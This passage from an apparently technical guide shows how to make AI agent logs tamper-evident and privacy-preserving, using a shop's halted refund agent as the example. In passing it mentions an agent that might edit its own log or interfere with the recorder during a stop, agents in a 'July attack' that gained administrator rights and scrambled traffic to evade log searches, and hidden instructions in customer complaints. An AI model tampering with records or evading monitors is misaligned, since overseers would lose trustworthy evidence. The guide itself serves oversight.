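The outcomes of some calls may still be unknown when the inquiry closes. Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations after an incident but doesn't guarantee to resolve them all. It tells businesses to contact support before repeating a payment whose outcome they can't establish. The closing entry should list such calls as having unknown outcomes and give the largest amount they could add to the total. If the outcome of refund 14 had remained unknown, the shop would have had to report losses of between €2,340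 and €2,520.

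## Making later changes detectable with hashes, signatures and outside copies

The shop closes its inquiry 31 days after the stop. An insurer who reads the record then could reasonably ask whether anyone has changed it since the stop. The manager who set the refund limit might have had a motive to change it, and an intruder or the agent itself might have been able to. Hashes, signatures and outside copies can make most later changes detectable, though they can't prevent every change.

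### Who can write to the record

The recorder needs its own account, with credentials that the agent can't read. That account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent's account should have no access to the storage. If the recorder and the agent share an account, an agent that can run code can edit the log. Separate accounts on one machine may not be enough, because an administrator can usually override such restrictions, and agents in the July attack gained administrator rights. The recorder is safer on another machine with a different administrator.

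These measures protect the record from the agent but not from the operator. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. Remote attestation, in which a machine provides signed evidence of what software it is running, is a partial remedy. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses it as evidence of where a record came from. An outsider could then check that the recorder ran the published code. However, a stolen attestation key would defeat the check, and some events might still never reach the recorder.

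### Write-once storage

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. Prevention takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The paper mentions that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Many cloud services now offer storage software that rejects changes until a set date.

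Write-once storage would stop the agent, and most intruders, from deleting the stop order. It is less convincing to the insurer because the shop owns the disc and could write a new one with a different history. The insurer couldn't tell which disc was older.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

```
previous-hash field of entry i  =  H(entry i−1)
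```

H is the hash function, usually SHA-256, which produces 256 bits however long the entry is. Entry i−1 contains the hash of entry i−2, so each hash depends on every earlier entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping.

The recorder must encode each entry as one exact sequence of bytes before hashing it. If one program stores an amount as "180" and another as "180.00", or they put the fields in a different order, the hashes won't match and an unchanged record will look altered. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by encoding entries in CBOR, a compact data format, under strict rules that fix the order of fields and how numbers are written.

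To make the chain easy to follow by hand, this example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The four entries below are from the shop's afternoon, with the entries in between left out.

| Entry | Number in the entry | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Hash of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund 12 requested, €180 | 180 | 000 | 180 |
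| 2. Refund 12 confirmed, €180 | 180 | 180 | 440 |
| 3. Stop ordered at a total of €2,160 | 2160 | 440 | 240 |
| 4. Main agent halted at 14:07:31 | 140731 | 240 | 411 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to €80. Its hash becomes 340 (7 × 180 + 80 = 1,340), but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 440, so a reader can see the mismatch. To hide the change, the person replaces 440 with 340 in entry 3. The hash of entry 3 is then 540, which doesn't match the 240 in entry 4. If the person corrects entry 4 as well, all four entries agree again and the final hash is 511. Only a reader who had recorded the original final hash, 411, somewhere else could detect the change.

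The last entry is even easier to alter. Moving the recorded halt time to 14:07:30 changes the entry's hash to 410, but no later entry contains the old hash. Someone could also delete entries 3 and 4, which would remove the stop from the record and leave a shorter chain that looks intact.

A real hash function has to be much stronger than this one, which gives refunds of €1,180 and €180 the same hash. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. But even with a perfect hash function, anyone who can rewrite the whole chain can recompute its hashes after changing a record. The chain is good evidence only if a recent hash is stored somewhere that person can't change it.

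### Merkle trees

To check refund 12 against a hash chain's final hash, an auditor needs every later entry, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree lets the shop prove that one entry belongs to a batch without handing over the other entries.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the hash of a tree like this, where ‖ means that the values are joined end to end:

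```
one entry:        MTH(d)  =  H(0x00 ‖ d)
several entries:  MTH(D)  =  H(0x01 ‖ MTH(left part) ‖ MTH(right part))
```

The number of entries in the left part is the largest power of two smaller than the total, so seven entries split into four on the left and three on the right. The different first bytes, 0x00 and 0x01, prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

```
                 root
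              /        \
            k            l
          /   \        /   \
         g     h      i     j
        / \   / \    / \    |
       a   b c   d  e   f   |
entry  1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the tree, the shop supplies the entry and the hashes c, g and l. The auditor hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches the root that the shop lodged earlier, the entry was in the batch and has not changed. For a batch of 100 entries, the proof needs at most seven hashes. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Crosby and Wallach needed 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

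The tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose the shop gave the auditor k when the log had four entries. Once the log has seven, the shop sends the new root and l. If k and l combine to give the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine both structures. Their recorder chains individual entries, builds a tree for each batch, and then links the batches:

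```
R(t)  =  H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))
```

M(t) is the root of batch t, and R(t−1) is the linked hash of the batch before it. The first batch uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier hash. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's linked hash no longer matches the records before it. But with a tree, as with a chain, a reader can't detect a complete rewrite without a root saved before it happened.

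### Signatures

If the recorder signs each batch hash, an intruder who can change the log files but doesn't have the secret key can't pass off a rewritten record as genuine. The signature also identifies which recorder wrote the batch, but it doesn't reliably show when the batch was written. It doesn't protect the record from anyone who has the key, which is a serious gap for the insurer because the shop has it.

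Someone may also steal the key. With an ordinary key, the thief could sign new versions of old entries. Schneier and Kelsey limit the damage by replacing the key after every entry:

```
key for entry j+1  =  H(key for entry j)
```

The recorder uses each key to compute a keyed fingerprint of the chain, then deletes the key. Someone who takes over the machine finds only the current key and can't work out the earlier ones, because reversing a hash function is impractical. Although they can delete old entries, they can't forge replacements.

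A second, trusted machine stores the first key, so it can compute all the later keys and check the log. With those keys, it could also forge entries. The scheme suits a company that wants to protect its logs from intruders, but it won't convince an outsider who distrusts the company that runs both machines.

### Trusted timestamps

A timestamping authority is an outside service that confirms that data existed by a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines a protocol in which the recorder sends a hash to the authority. The authority adds the time, signs both and returns them as a token. It never receives the record itself, and the token doesn't identify who asked for it.

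A token dated 14:07:40 would show that the shop's stop order existed by then, so the shop couldn't have written it the next morning after discovering the loss. It would not show that the order was given at 14:07:30, or that anything in the entry was true.

The recorder can also establish an earliest time for later entries by writing each token into the log when it arrives, because those entries depend on a signature that nobody could have known in advance. If the previous token was dated 14:06:50, the recorder must have added the stop order to the chain between 14:06:50 and 14:07:40.

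Fifty seconds is a long time in an emergency stop. Tokens for individual entries would help, but their precision is limited by the accuracy of the authority's clock. If the clock is accurate to within one second, two tokens have to be more than two seconds apart to show which came first, unless the authority guarantees their order. A token for a whole batch also can't prove that a request entry existed before a refund that went out a second later. To prove that, the recorder would have to get a token for the request entry before releasing the refund.

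Timestamps help readers identify genuine signatures after someone steals the recorder's key. Without them, a thief who takes the key on Friday can forge signatures dated Thursday, and readers can't tell those from the genuine ones. If the recorder had each signature timestamped at signing, the timestamp tokens would show which signatures existed before the theft.

The authority's own key could leak too, and nobody could then trust a token signed with it. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities. They also recommend having old tokens timestamped again, because every key has a limited life. The shop would need to do this if it kept the record for many years.

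### Transparency logs

A timestamping authority will timestamp any hash it receives. The shop could prepare two versions of the afternoon's record, one with a manager's approval for refund 12 and one without, and obtain a token for each. It could then show one to the payment provider and the other to the insurer. Both versions would have valid chains, signatures and tokens, so neither reader would have reason to suspect that another version existed. Researchers call this equivocation, or a fork.

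A transparency log makes a fork harder to hide because other people can read the log. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which publishes the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Website owners can check the logs for certificates wrongly issued for their sites. Merkle proofs let anyone check that a log includes a particular certificate and has not dropped older ones.

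The company running the log could still show different versions of it to different readers. Laurie and colleagues warn of this risk, which means readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party. Two readers could discover the discrepancy by comparing the root hashes they received, but the document leaves it to others to work out how.

In June 2026 the IETF published a more general design, known as SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks a signed statement, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can verify the receipt without contacting the service. The design is for software supply chains, but the shop could use it for batch hashes without sending the entries themselves, and could register the same hash with several independent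 services.

Registration shows that the shop made a statement, not that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues note that an issuer can register some statements and withhold others. Readers also can't assume that the log lists statements in the order the issuer signed them, unless the service's policy specifies this. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. The shop should therefore save its receipts and register important hashes with more than one service.

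Several people are adapting SCITT to AI agents. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) argues that registration protects against forks and missing final entries, which a chain signed only by its owner can't do. In another draft submitted to the IETF, the agent's operator issues the records and an independent custodian runs the log. This separation seems more important than the exact format, which is far from settled. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) compares its own proposal with at least five others. A company that starts now should keep its hashes in a simple form that it can move to another system.

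### Public blockchains

A public blockchain is a database that many independent computers maintain, so no single company can easily rewrite it. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues sends the blockchain the 32-byte hash of each batch and a hash that points back to the previous batch. The blockchain stores both hashes with the batch number, the sender's identity and the time. If the same sender later submits a different hash for the same batch, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

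Readers don't have to agree in advance on a company to run the log, but they do need to know which sender identity belongs to the shop, because otherwise the shop could record a second history under another identity. The shop should publish that sender identity before any dispute.

The blockchain also doesn't contain the shop's entries, so if the shop loses them, the hash will prove only that a record existed. An operator can delay submitting a hash while it decides what the record should contain, so someone outside has to watch for late hashes.

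### After someone takes over the recorder

All of these methods protect only entries that the recording machine made before an attacker took it over. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) limits its guarantee in this way, and the earlier conference paper explains that the machine will write whatever the attacker wants after the takeover.

If an intruder took over the shop's recorder at 14:00, the stop order of 14:07:30 could have a correct hash, a genuine signature and a trusted timestamp and still be false. These methods would make later changes to the entry detectable, but they would not show whether it was true when recorded. The shop would have to check anything dated after 14:00 against evidence from other systems, such as the payment provider's list.

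Entries from before the 14:00 takeover are reliable if their hash had already been sent off the machine. If the last outside copy was from 13:50, the intruder could rewrite the ten minutes that followed, unless the recorder had been replacing its keys and deleting the old ones. Investigators therefore need to know both when the takeover happened and when each hash was sent. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the July message board elsewhere every hour, the outside investigators could have checked the older messages for tampering and doubted only the newer ones.

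How often to send copies depends on how soon an attack might succeed. Schneier and Kelsey say that if a machine is likely to be compromised once a minute, it should send its entries at least once or twice a minute. They designed their method for devices that are often offline, such as smart cards. When a reliable connection is always available, they recommend sending each entry to a trusted machine as it is made. Most business agents need a network connection to work, so they can usually do this. It preserves the entries themselves as well as proof that they existed.

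### What the tampering tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well each layer detects changes in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. They edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions, including the last two, and also created forks. Each percentage is the share of changes that the checking program found.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Chain, batches and blockchain |
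|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The detection rate was 90% because the chain caught changes at nine of the ten positions tested and missed them only at the last entry. Testing all 10,000 positions would have raised the rate to 99.99%, but the chain would still have missed changes to the last entry, which may be the most important one in an emergency.

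Merkle batches closed this gap because the recorder had saved the hash of every entry when it sealed the batch. However, the test's 10,000 entries filled exactly 100 batches of 100, so the last entry was in a sealed batch. A real stop can come partway through a batch, before the recorder has saved the hashes that would reveal a change to the last entry.

The simulated edits were also fairly clumsy. They broke the chain, which means the test didn't recompute the later hashes as the person in the worked example did. An intruder who could rewrite the entries, the chain and the saved batch hashes could make them all agree. The researchers acknowledge that once an intruder has taken over the machine, detecting that the end of the log has been cut off requires copies on another machine.

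The fork result shows that a reader needs something outside the log to compare it with, but not that this has to be a blockchain. The researchers didn't test signed batch hashes or timestamps from an authority, and they say that this comparison still needs to be done. The insurer could have detected a fork in the same way if it had received each batch hash by e-mail as the shop produced it.

### What the protection costs

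The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At these rates, the 77 entries from the main agent's tool calls would take about 4 milliseconds and 39 kilobytes. Nearly all the extra time came from the hash chain. The new data format was faster than plain logging, at 6 microseconds, because the prototype's JSON software is slow.

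The slowest events were those that closed a batch, because the recorder then had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. This took roughly 30 milliseconds, excluding the time spent sending the transaction over the network, which a working system would do in the background.

The larger choice is how often to send a hash to the blockchain. Sending hashes more often, for smaller batches of entries, costs more but leaves fewer entries exposed if someone takes over the recorder. The cost estimate is for 100,000 events at an assumed rate of one per second.

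| Entries per batch | Longest exposure | Ethereum's main network | Cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers projected these costs by measuring the computing work for 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying it by assumed fees and an Ethereum price of $2,500. If fees rose tenfold, so would the costs. Many cheaper networks also depend on a single operator to order their transactions. If that operator fails, new hashes have to wait or go through a more expensive route.

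The exposure time can be much longer for a slow agent. If the refund agent's run had started at 13:30, it would have produced about two entries a minute, and a batch of 100 would have taken about 48 minutes to fill. The stop would have come before the batch was full, so no outside hash would have protected any of the run's entries. The shop should therefore close a batch after a fixed number of entries or a fixed time, such as one minute, whichever comes first.

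### Closing the batch at a stop

The stop order and the report that the agent has halted are often among the last entries in a log, which are the ones a hash chain protects least. Someone who wants to hide a late or failed stop has a motive to change these entries. A halted agent produces no more entries, so the current batch may never fill. A stop should therefore close the batch and send its hash outside at once.

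For the shop, this could work as follows:

1. At 14:07:30, the recorder writes the stop order, closes the batch and sends the hash outside. The stop goes ahead without waiting for a reply.
2. At 14:07:34, when the second agent has halted, the recorder writes the final times and closes another batch.
3. The recorder puts later findings, such as the provider's answer about refund 13, in new batches linked to the earlier ones.

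The first hash protects the order even if the agent interferes with the recorder during the halt. The second protects the evidence of whether the stop worked. At the researchers' assumed fees, two extra transactions would cost about half a cent on the cheaper network and about $14 on the main one. The shop should submit the number of entries with each hash so that a reader can immediately see if the final entries are missing.

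In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the recorder closes a log by writing a final entry and then deleting the current key. Someone who takes over the machine later can't alter the closed log without detection, or cut it short and add a convincing new ending. The recorder also notifies the trusted machine when it starts a log, so deleting the whole file would be noticeable too. Someone should investigate a missing closing entry, but it isn't proof of tampering, since the machine may have crashed.

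The recorder should close the batch itself rather than wait for a request from the agent's program, which could crash on exit before sending one. A recorder on another machine could close the batch after a minute without new entries and record that it had received no final message.

If the shop restores the recorder from a backup made at 14:00, the recorder may continue from an old entry and accidentally fork the log. The restarted recorder should instead begin a new log that refers to the last externally stored hash and includes an entry explaining the restart.

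### Choosing by who must be convinced

The right combination depends mainly on who will read the record and whom they already trust.

| Who must be convinced | Reasonable choice | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own managers | Hash chain and write-once storage, under a separate administrator | The administrator |
| An auditor or insurer known in advance | The same, with each batch hash sent to them or timestamped | Their own copy of the hashes, or the timestamping authority |
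| Several companies that work together | A transparency log that they have agreed on | The company that runs the log |
| Strangers who have agreed on nothing | A public blockchain | The network, and the shop's published identity |

Bindschaedler and colleagues largely agree. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties have already agreed on one. They think a blockchain is worth the extra work when the parties have no such agreement.

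Blockchain may be useful in fewer disputes than this suggests. An insurer could accept a token from a well-known timestamping authority even if nobody had mentioned that authority before the dispute. The token wouldn't rule out a second version of the record, but many disputes are only about whether someone changed an entry afterwards. A blockchain makes sense for a dispute like the one between OpenAI and Hugging Face because they had no agreed intermediary before July.

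For the refund agent, it is probably enough for the shop to copy each entry to a separately managed account, chain the entries, and e-mail a hash to its outside accountant every hour and after every stop. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as only 64 characters. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version for people who have only a telephone, in which someone reads out a hash shortened to 20 digits.

This arrangement depends on the accountant keeping the e-mails. If the shop can't count on that, it can have two authorities timestamp the same hashes. A transparency log or blockchain would be worthwhile if the shop regularly had to settle disputes with companies that didn't trust its accountant. Whichever option it chooses, the hashes it sends outside should cover whole batches, because a hash of a single customer's details can help someone work out those details.

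## Deciding what content to keep and protecting sensitive data

The log entries for refund 12 refer to complaint 5120. Suppose the customer wrote there that she has Parkinson's disease and that the kettle's loose lid scalded her hand. The shop may need this text to find out why the agent paid her. But she wrote it to get her money back, and she probably did not expect an accountant, an insurer or a thief to read it.

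### Complete logs and minimal logs

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for the agent's other components. They expect incident reports to omit or redact sensitive material, so investigators who need more detail will have to consult the fuller log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected.

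The best argument for keeping everything is that nobody can go back and record an input after learning that it mattered. Khan and K S (2026) ran into this problem in *Soei*, a study of 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. They built a log that left out all messages, commands and file contents, and wrote rules to detect whether the agent had checked its work after changing code. Under the first version of the rules, 42% of cases appeared to have no check. Khan read the original tool calls for 30 of those cases and found a check in 10. After several corrections, the share of cases without a detected check fell to 25%. The researchers found these errors by reading commands that their log would not have preserved.

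However, Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log may contain the user's task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a "high-value target". A thief could find information from the shop's order system, mailbox and payment account in one place, instead of having to break into each. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, add that if agents take over many everyday activities, information about an agent might amount to information about its user. They warn that governments or deployers could abuse their power by using this information for excessive surveillance.

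An append-only log makes any mistake permanent. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) argues that a system for controlling agents can end up collecting its customers' most heavily regulated data in the component that is hardest to change.

The two sides overlap a good deal. Carson Ezell and Alan Chan co-wrote both the paper that recommends complete records and the one that recommends collecting less when the risk is low. Surapani and colleagues also want detailed logs, with sensitive fields redacted, and Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy law or a confidentiality agreement can rule out keeping some material. They disagree mainly about what to record during ordinary runs, before anyone knows whether something will go wrong.

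### What logs have exposed

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) documents a large exposure of this kind in applications that people run on platforms for sharing AI models. Two of the platforms, Hugging Face and Replicate, let anyone read the runtime logs of public applications. These logs contained login tokens, secrets that programs had printed by accident, users' prompts, and other confidential data. This shows that the data was exposed, but not that a criminal read it.

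Accidentally printing a secret is more dangerous when an agent runs the program. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested 17,022 skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent frameworks give the model whatever a program prints. A password printed for debugging becomes part of the model's input, and a recorder that keeps complete inputs will store it too.

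Once a secret is in the context, the agent may repeat it. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 records, across 16 of the 45 sessions.

| Where the string appeared | Records |
|---|---|
| The developer's prompts | 44 |
| The agent's messages | 654 |
| Arguments of tool calls | 628 |

The 208 high-confidence matches came from only five different tokens, an average of about 42 matches per token. Deleting the prompt that first contained a password would leave most of the copies in place. The sessions came from one developer and one product, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere. Some of the less certain matches could also be false alarms.

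Information about the customer's illness could end up in several of the shop's records in the same way. The scaffolding resends the earlier context to the model with each new request, so the text of complaint 5120 may also be in the model's inputs for refunds 13, 14 and 15.

### Three levels of capture

The shop can keep only the log entries, the entries plus the encrypted payloads, or both plus a full snapshot of the agent's state. The table compares these levels for the refund run, using entries like the two shown earlier for refund 12.

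| Question | Entries only | Entries and encrypted payloads | Entries, payloads and snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what ordered the stop, and why? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which agent, version and configuration was running? | Version numbers and hashes | Also the instructions sent to the model | Also settings and active safeguards |
| What was the agent doing, and what information had it received? | Only that it had read complaint 5120 | Yes, with the complaint's text | Also what it had planned next |
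| Which actions did it take? | 39 of the 40 calls, without the wording of messages | The same 39 calls in full | All 40, including refund 15 in the queue |
| Under whose authority? | The limit, credential and delegation | Also the text that any approver saw | Also permissions it held but had not used |
| What effects remain in other systems? | Only with the payment provider's help | Only with the provider's help | The same, plus a list of queued work |
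| Did the stop work? | Yes, as far as the recorder saw every call | The same | The same, plus work that could still start |
| *Where is the illness recorded?* | Nowhere, unless a readable field repeats it | In one or more encrypted payloads | Also in the saved context, and perhaps in long-term memory |

Entries alone are enough to calculate what the agent paid, compare each payment with its limit and judge the timing of the stop, but they are poor evidence of why the agent paid. If complaint 5120 had contained a hidden instruction, the entries would show that the agent had read the complaint but would not include the complaint's text.

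Payloads add most of the missing evidence and most of the personal data. The snapshot adds less new evidence about refund 12, but refund 15 appears only there. The snapshot also creates another copy of the complaint.

For an agent that can make payments, the shop should keep entries and encrypted payloads for every run, and take a snapshot whenever it stops one. It needs to keep payloads from the start of each run because the text that caused a problem may have arrived half an hour before the stop. For an agent that only tells customers the shop's opening hours, entries are probably enough. Chan and colleagues also think that riskier activities can justify collecting more. The shop decides separately how long to keep payloads from runs that end normally.

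Saving storage space is a weak reason to keep less content, at least at this scale. Khan and K S studied transcripts covering more than five months of one developer's work. The original transcripts took up 76 MB, compared with 15 MB for the log without content.

### Lists of permitted fields

A permitted-field list names the fields that the recorder may copy into a log entry, and the recorder leaves out everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden fields. If the payment provider started sending customers' dates of birth in a new field, a recorder using a forbidden-field list would log them until someone noticed, while one using a permitted-field list would omit them from the start. It would also omit a useful new field, such as one showing that a refund was only partial, and the shop might not discover this until an investigator needed the field.

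Identifying information can still be useful in a less specific form. Oswal's system sorts fields into three groups, based on what information is needed to apply the rules for approving an action.

| Kind of field | Example | What goes into the log |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to a rule and not identifying | Number of attachments | The value itself |
| Useful to a rule but identifying | Recipient's e-mail address | Only the part after the @ |
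| Not useful to any rule | Subject of an e-mail | Nothing readable |

Of the 19 fields in Oswal's reference set, 11 go into the log unchanged, six go into it in less specific form, and two stay out. The set is the developers' own, so these proportions are weak evidence about other companies. For refund 12, the shop could record "order covered by the recall: yes" instead of the customer's name and what she bought.

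A permitted field can still let sensitive information through if it accepts free text. If the agent wrote "scalded hand, customer has Parkinson's" in the field for a refund's reason, the illness would become a permanent part of the log. The recorder should accept only codes from a fixed list in that field, such as "product recall". The name of an outside service can also reveal sensitive information. Oswal's example is a call to a specialist medical service, which indicates something about a person's health even without identifiers. Oswal has no remedy for this, because a rule about which services an agent may use cannot be applied without the service's name.

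Reducing a value to a less sensitive form can also fail. Oswal's software was supposed to remove identifiers from file locations, but its first version left "patient-record-778812" intact. It looked for parts of the location that were entirely numeric or had another standard format, and this one mixed a number with words. A test caught the error by searching the whole output for the number, not just the expected field. The developers then changed the software to drop the last part of every location. Rules can no longer tell file types apart, but the protection doesn't depend on recognizing every format. The shop should likewise prefer leaving out a whole field to trying to clean it.

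A change to the list is easy to miss because it doesn't cause an error. If someone moved the e-mail subject into the first group, every later subject would go into the log, even though nobody had given the agent any new permission. Oswal also reports that a copy of the list in one version of the software no longer matched the original. The main version now sends a hash of the list it applied, and the system logs any mismatch. A simpler option for the shop would be to give each list a version number, include that number in every entry and record who changed the list.

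Redacting a record before hashing it also means that the hash covers only the redacted version, and an auditor can't tell what is missing. Oswal's system avoids this by hashing the full parameters first and reducing them afterwards. The company can later change which fields are readable without affecting any earlier hash. However, a plain hash of the full parameters can reveal information about them.

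### References instead of copies

An entry can refer to complaint 5120 and include a hash of its text, while the text stays in the customer-service system. The shop then has one copy to protect instead of several. But the investigation depends on that system keeping the same version. If an employee later edits the complaint, investigators can use the hash to detect the change but not to recover the original.

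References are riskier for material the shop doesn't control, because an attacker who hid an instruction on a web page can remove it after the agent has read it. The shop should therefore keep an encrypted copy of outside material, and use references for its own records if the system that holds them preserves old versions. The recorder should hash the text as the model received it, because the scaffolding may have shortened or converted the original.

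References can also reduce repetition in the stored copies of the model's inputs. The recorder can store the complaint once and mark where it belongs in each input, rather than storing it again for refunds 13, 14 and 15. It still needs to record the exact order and wording of everything else so that an investigator can rebuild what the model received.

### Secret scanning and automatic redaction

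A secret scanner searches text for patterns that indicate a credential. Khan and K S looked for the token formats used by GitHub, AWS and Slack, the opening lines of private keys, and text that assigns a password. Their design replaces each match with a placeholder labeled with its type. In an append-only log, the scan must run before the recorder writes the entry, since nobody can remove the secret afterwards.

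The finished log contained no matches, but this is weak evidence that the scanner works, because the log left out nearly all text. A pattern search also can't find a secret that doesn't fit its patterns, so it would probably miss "the password is our dog's name and then 2019".

There appears to be no published miss rate for automatic redaction of agent logs. The nearest figure comes from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets because the agents had scrambled much of their traffic. An ordinary refund agent has no obvious reason to scramble its traffic, so a miss rate of 75% is probably far too pessimistic for the shop. But even a scanner that missed only 1% of the 1,326 records with possible credentials would let about 13 through.

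The shop can estimate its miss rate by planting 300 invented passwords, names and illnesses in test runs and counting how many reach the log. If nine do, the estimated rate is about 3%. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The result applies only to the kinds of information the shop planted.

Personal information is harder to detect than passwords because it often has no fixed format. A scanner with a list of illnesses would find "Parkinson's", but not "my hands shake and the tablets have stopped helping", which reveals almost as much. Redaction can also remove too much. If a hidden instruction told the agent to send data to an e-mail address, a scanner might delete that address as personal information, although it could be the investigator's best lead.

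Credentials and personal information therefore need different treatment. A password is of little use as evidence if the entry identifies the credential in another way, so the recorder should remove it before writing the entry. The complaint might explain the whole incident, so the shop should encrypt it in full and redact only the copies it gives to others. The shop also can't undo a leak of the customer's diagnosis, whereas it can replace a leaked password within minutes.

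### Replacement identifiers

Pseudonyms can protect customers as well as staff. The log might refer to "customer C-418", while a separate table links C-418 to a person. Anyone reading the log can then see that two refunds went to the same customer without learning who she is. Ezell and colleagues recommend anonymized identifiers for users and sessions even though they want the log to be complete.

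This protection fails if someone obtains the table, or if other details identify the person. An employee with access to the order system could look up order 7731 and find the customer's name. Replacing her name in a field also leaves it in any complaint she signed. If the shop uses C-418 for years, the log builds up a history of one person. A new identifier for each investigation would prevent this, but it would also hide the fact that the same customer appears in several incidents.

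### Why a plain hash of a phone number is reversible

Using a hash of the customer's phone number as her identifier would not keep the number secret, although it would remove the need for a table. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

If phone numbers have nine digits after the country code, there are one billion possibilities. Khan and K S's program checked about 126,000 log entries a second on a single laptop core, computing one SHA-256 hash for each. Checking an entry takes more work than hashing a phone number, so someone guessing numbers could probably go at least as fast.

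```
1,000,000,000 numbers ÷ 126,000 per second  ≈  7,940 seconds  ≈  2.2 hours
```

Specialized hardware is much faster. The last column of the table assumes an illustrative rate of one billion hashes a second.

| Hashed value | Possible values | At 126,000 a second | At one billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth within the past 100 years | About 36,500 | 0.3 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
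| Six-digit record number | 1 million | 8 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| Nine-digit phone number | 1 billion | 2.2 hours | 1 second |
| Random 128-bit value | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | More than 10²⁵ years | More than 10²² years |

These are the times for trying every value, so finding a match would take about half as long on average. Someone could also save the billion hashes in a table and use it to look up every customer in the log.

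Hashes of whole payloads can have the same weakness. Oswal's log contains a plain SHA-256 hash of an action's parameters, so an auditor can check whether a possible set of parameters is the right one. Anyone else who obtains the log can check guesses in the same way. A long e-mail is fairly hard to guess, because every character has to match. But if the only unknown part of a request were the six-digit number in "patient-record-778812", a laptop could try all the possibilities in about eight seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe any protection against guessing for their payload hashes either.

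One solution is to combine the phone number with a secret key before hashing it. HMAC is a standard method for this:

```
customer fingerprint  =  HMAC(secret key, phone number)
```

Without the key, a guesser can't compute fingerprints to compare with those in the log. If the key is a random 128-bit value, trying every key is infeasible. The same phone number always produces the same fingerprint, so the shop can find all refunds to one customer, but anyone with the log can also see which refunds went to the same customer. If the key leaks, every phone number is again open to the two-hour search, so the shop should store the key separately from the log.

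The other solution is to add a new random value to each payload:

```
payload hash  =  H(random value ‖ payload)
```

The recorder must keep the random value with the encrypted payload, not in the readable entry, so that a guesser has to guess both the payload and the random value. If the random value were in the readable entry, a guesser could include it in each guess, and it would only prevent the use of a precomputed table.

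The shop needs HMAC for customer identifiers, so that it can find repeated refunds to the same person. It needs a separate random value for each payload hash, so that it can reveal one payload and its random value without making the others easier to guess. If it used one secret key for all payload hashes, an auditor would need that key to check a single payload, and could then test guesses about the rest. With either method, the result may still legally count as personal data.

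### A separate key for each event

Encrypting payloads and storing them apart from the log lets the shop share the log entries without their contents. But an auditor will sometimes need to read a few payloads, and a single key for the whole store would open all of them. The recorder designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues gives each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three.

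The keys come from one master secret. HKDF is a standard function that derives new keys from an existing one and can't be reversed:

```
batch key  =  HKDF(master secret, batch number)
event key  =  HKDF(batch key, event ID)
```

Suppose the insurer's auditor wants to read the payloads for the stop order and for the request and result of refund 12.

1. The auditor picks the three events from the readable entries.
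2. The shop computes the three event keys and hands them over with the encrypted payloads and their random values.
3. The auditor decrypts each payload, hashes it with its random value and compares the result with the hash in the entry.
4. The auditor uses a Merkle proof to check that each entry belongs to a batch whose hash the shop had lodged outside.

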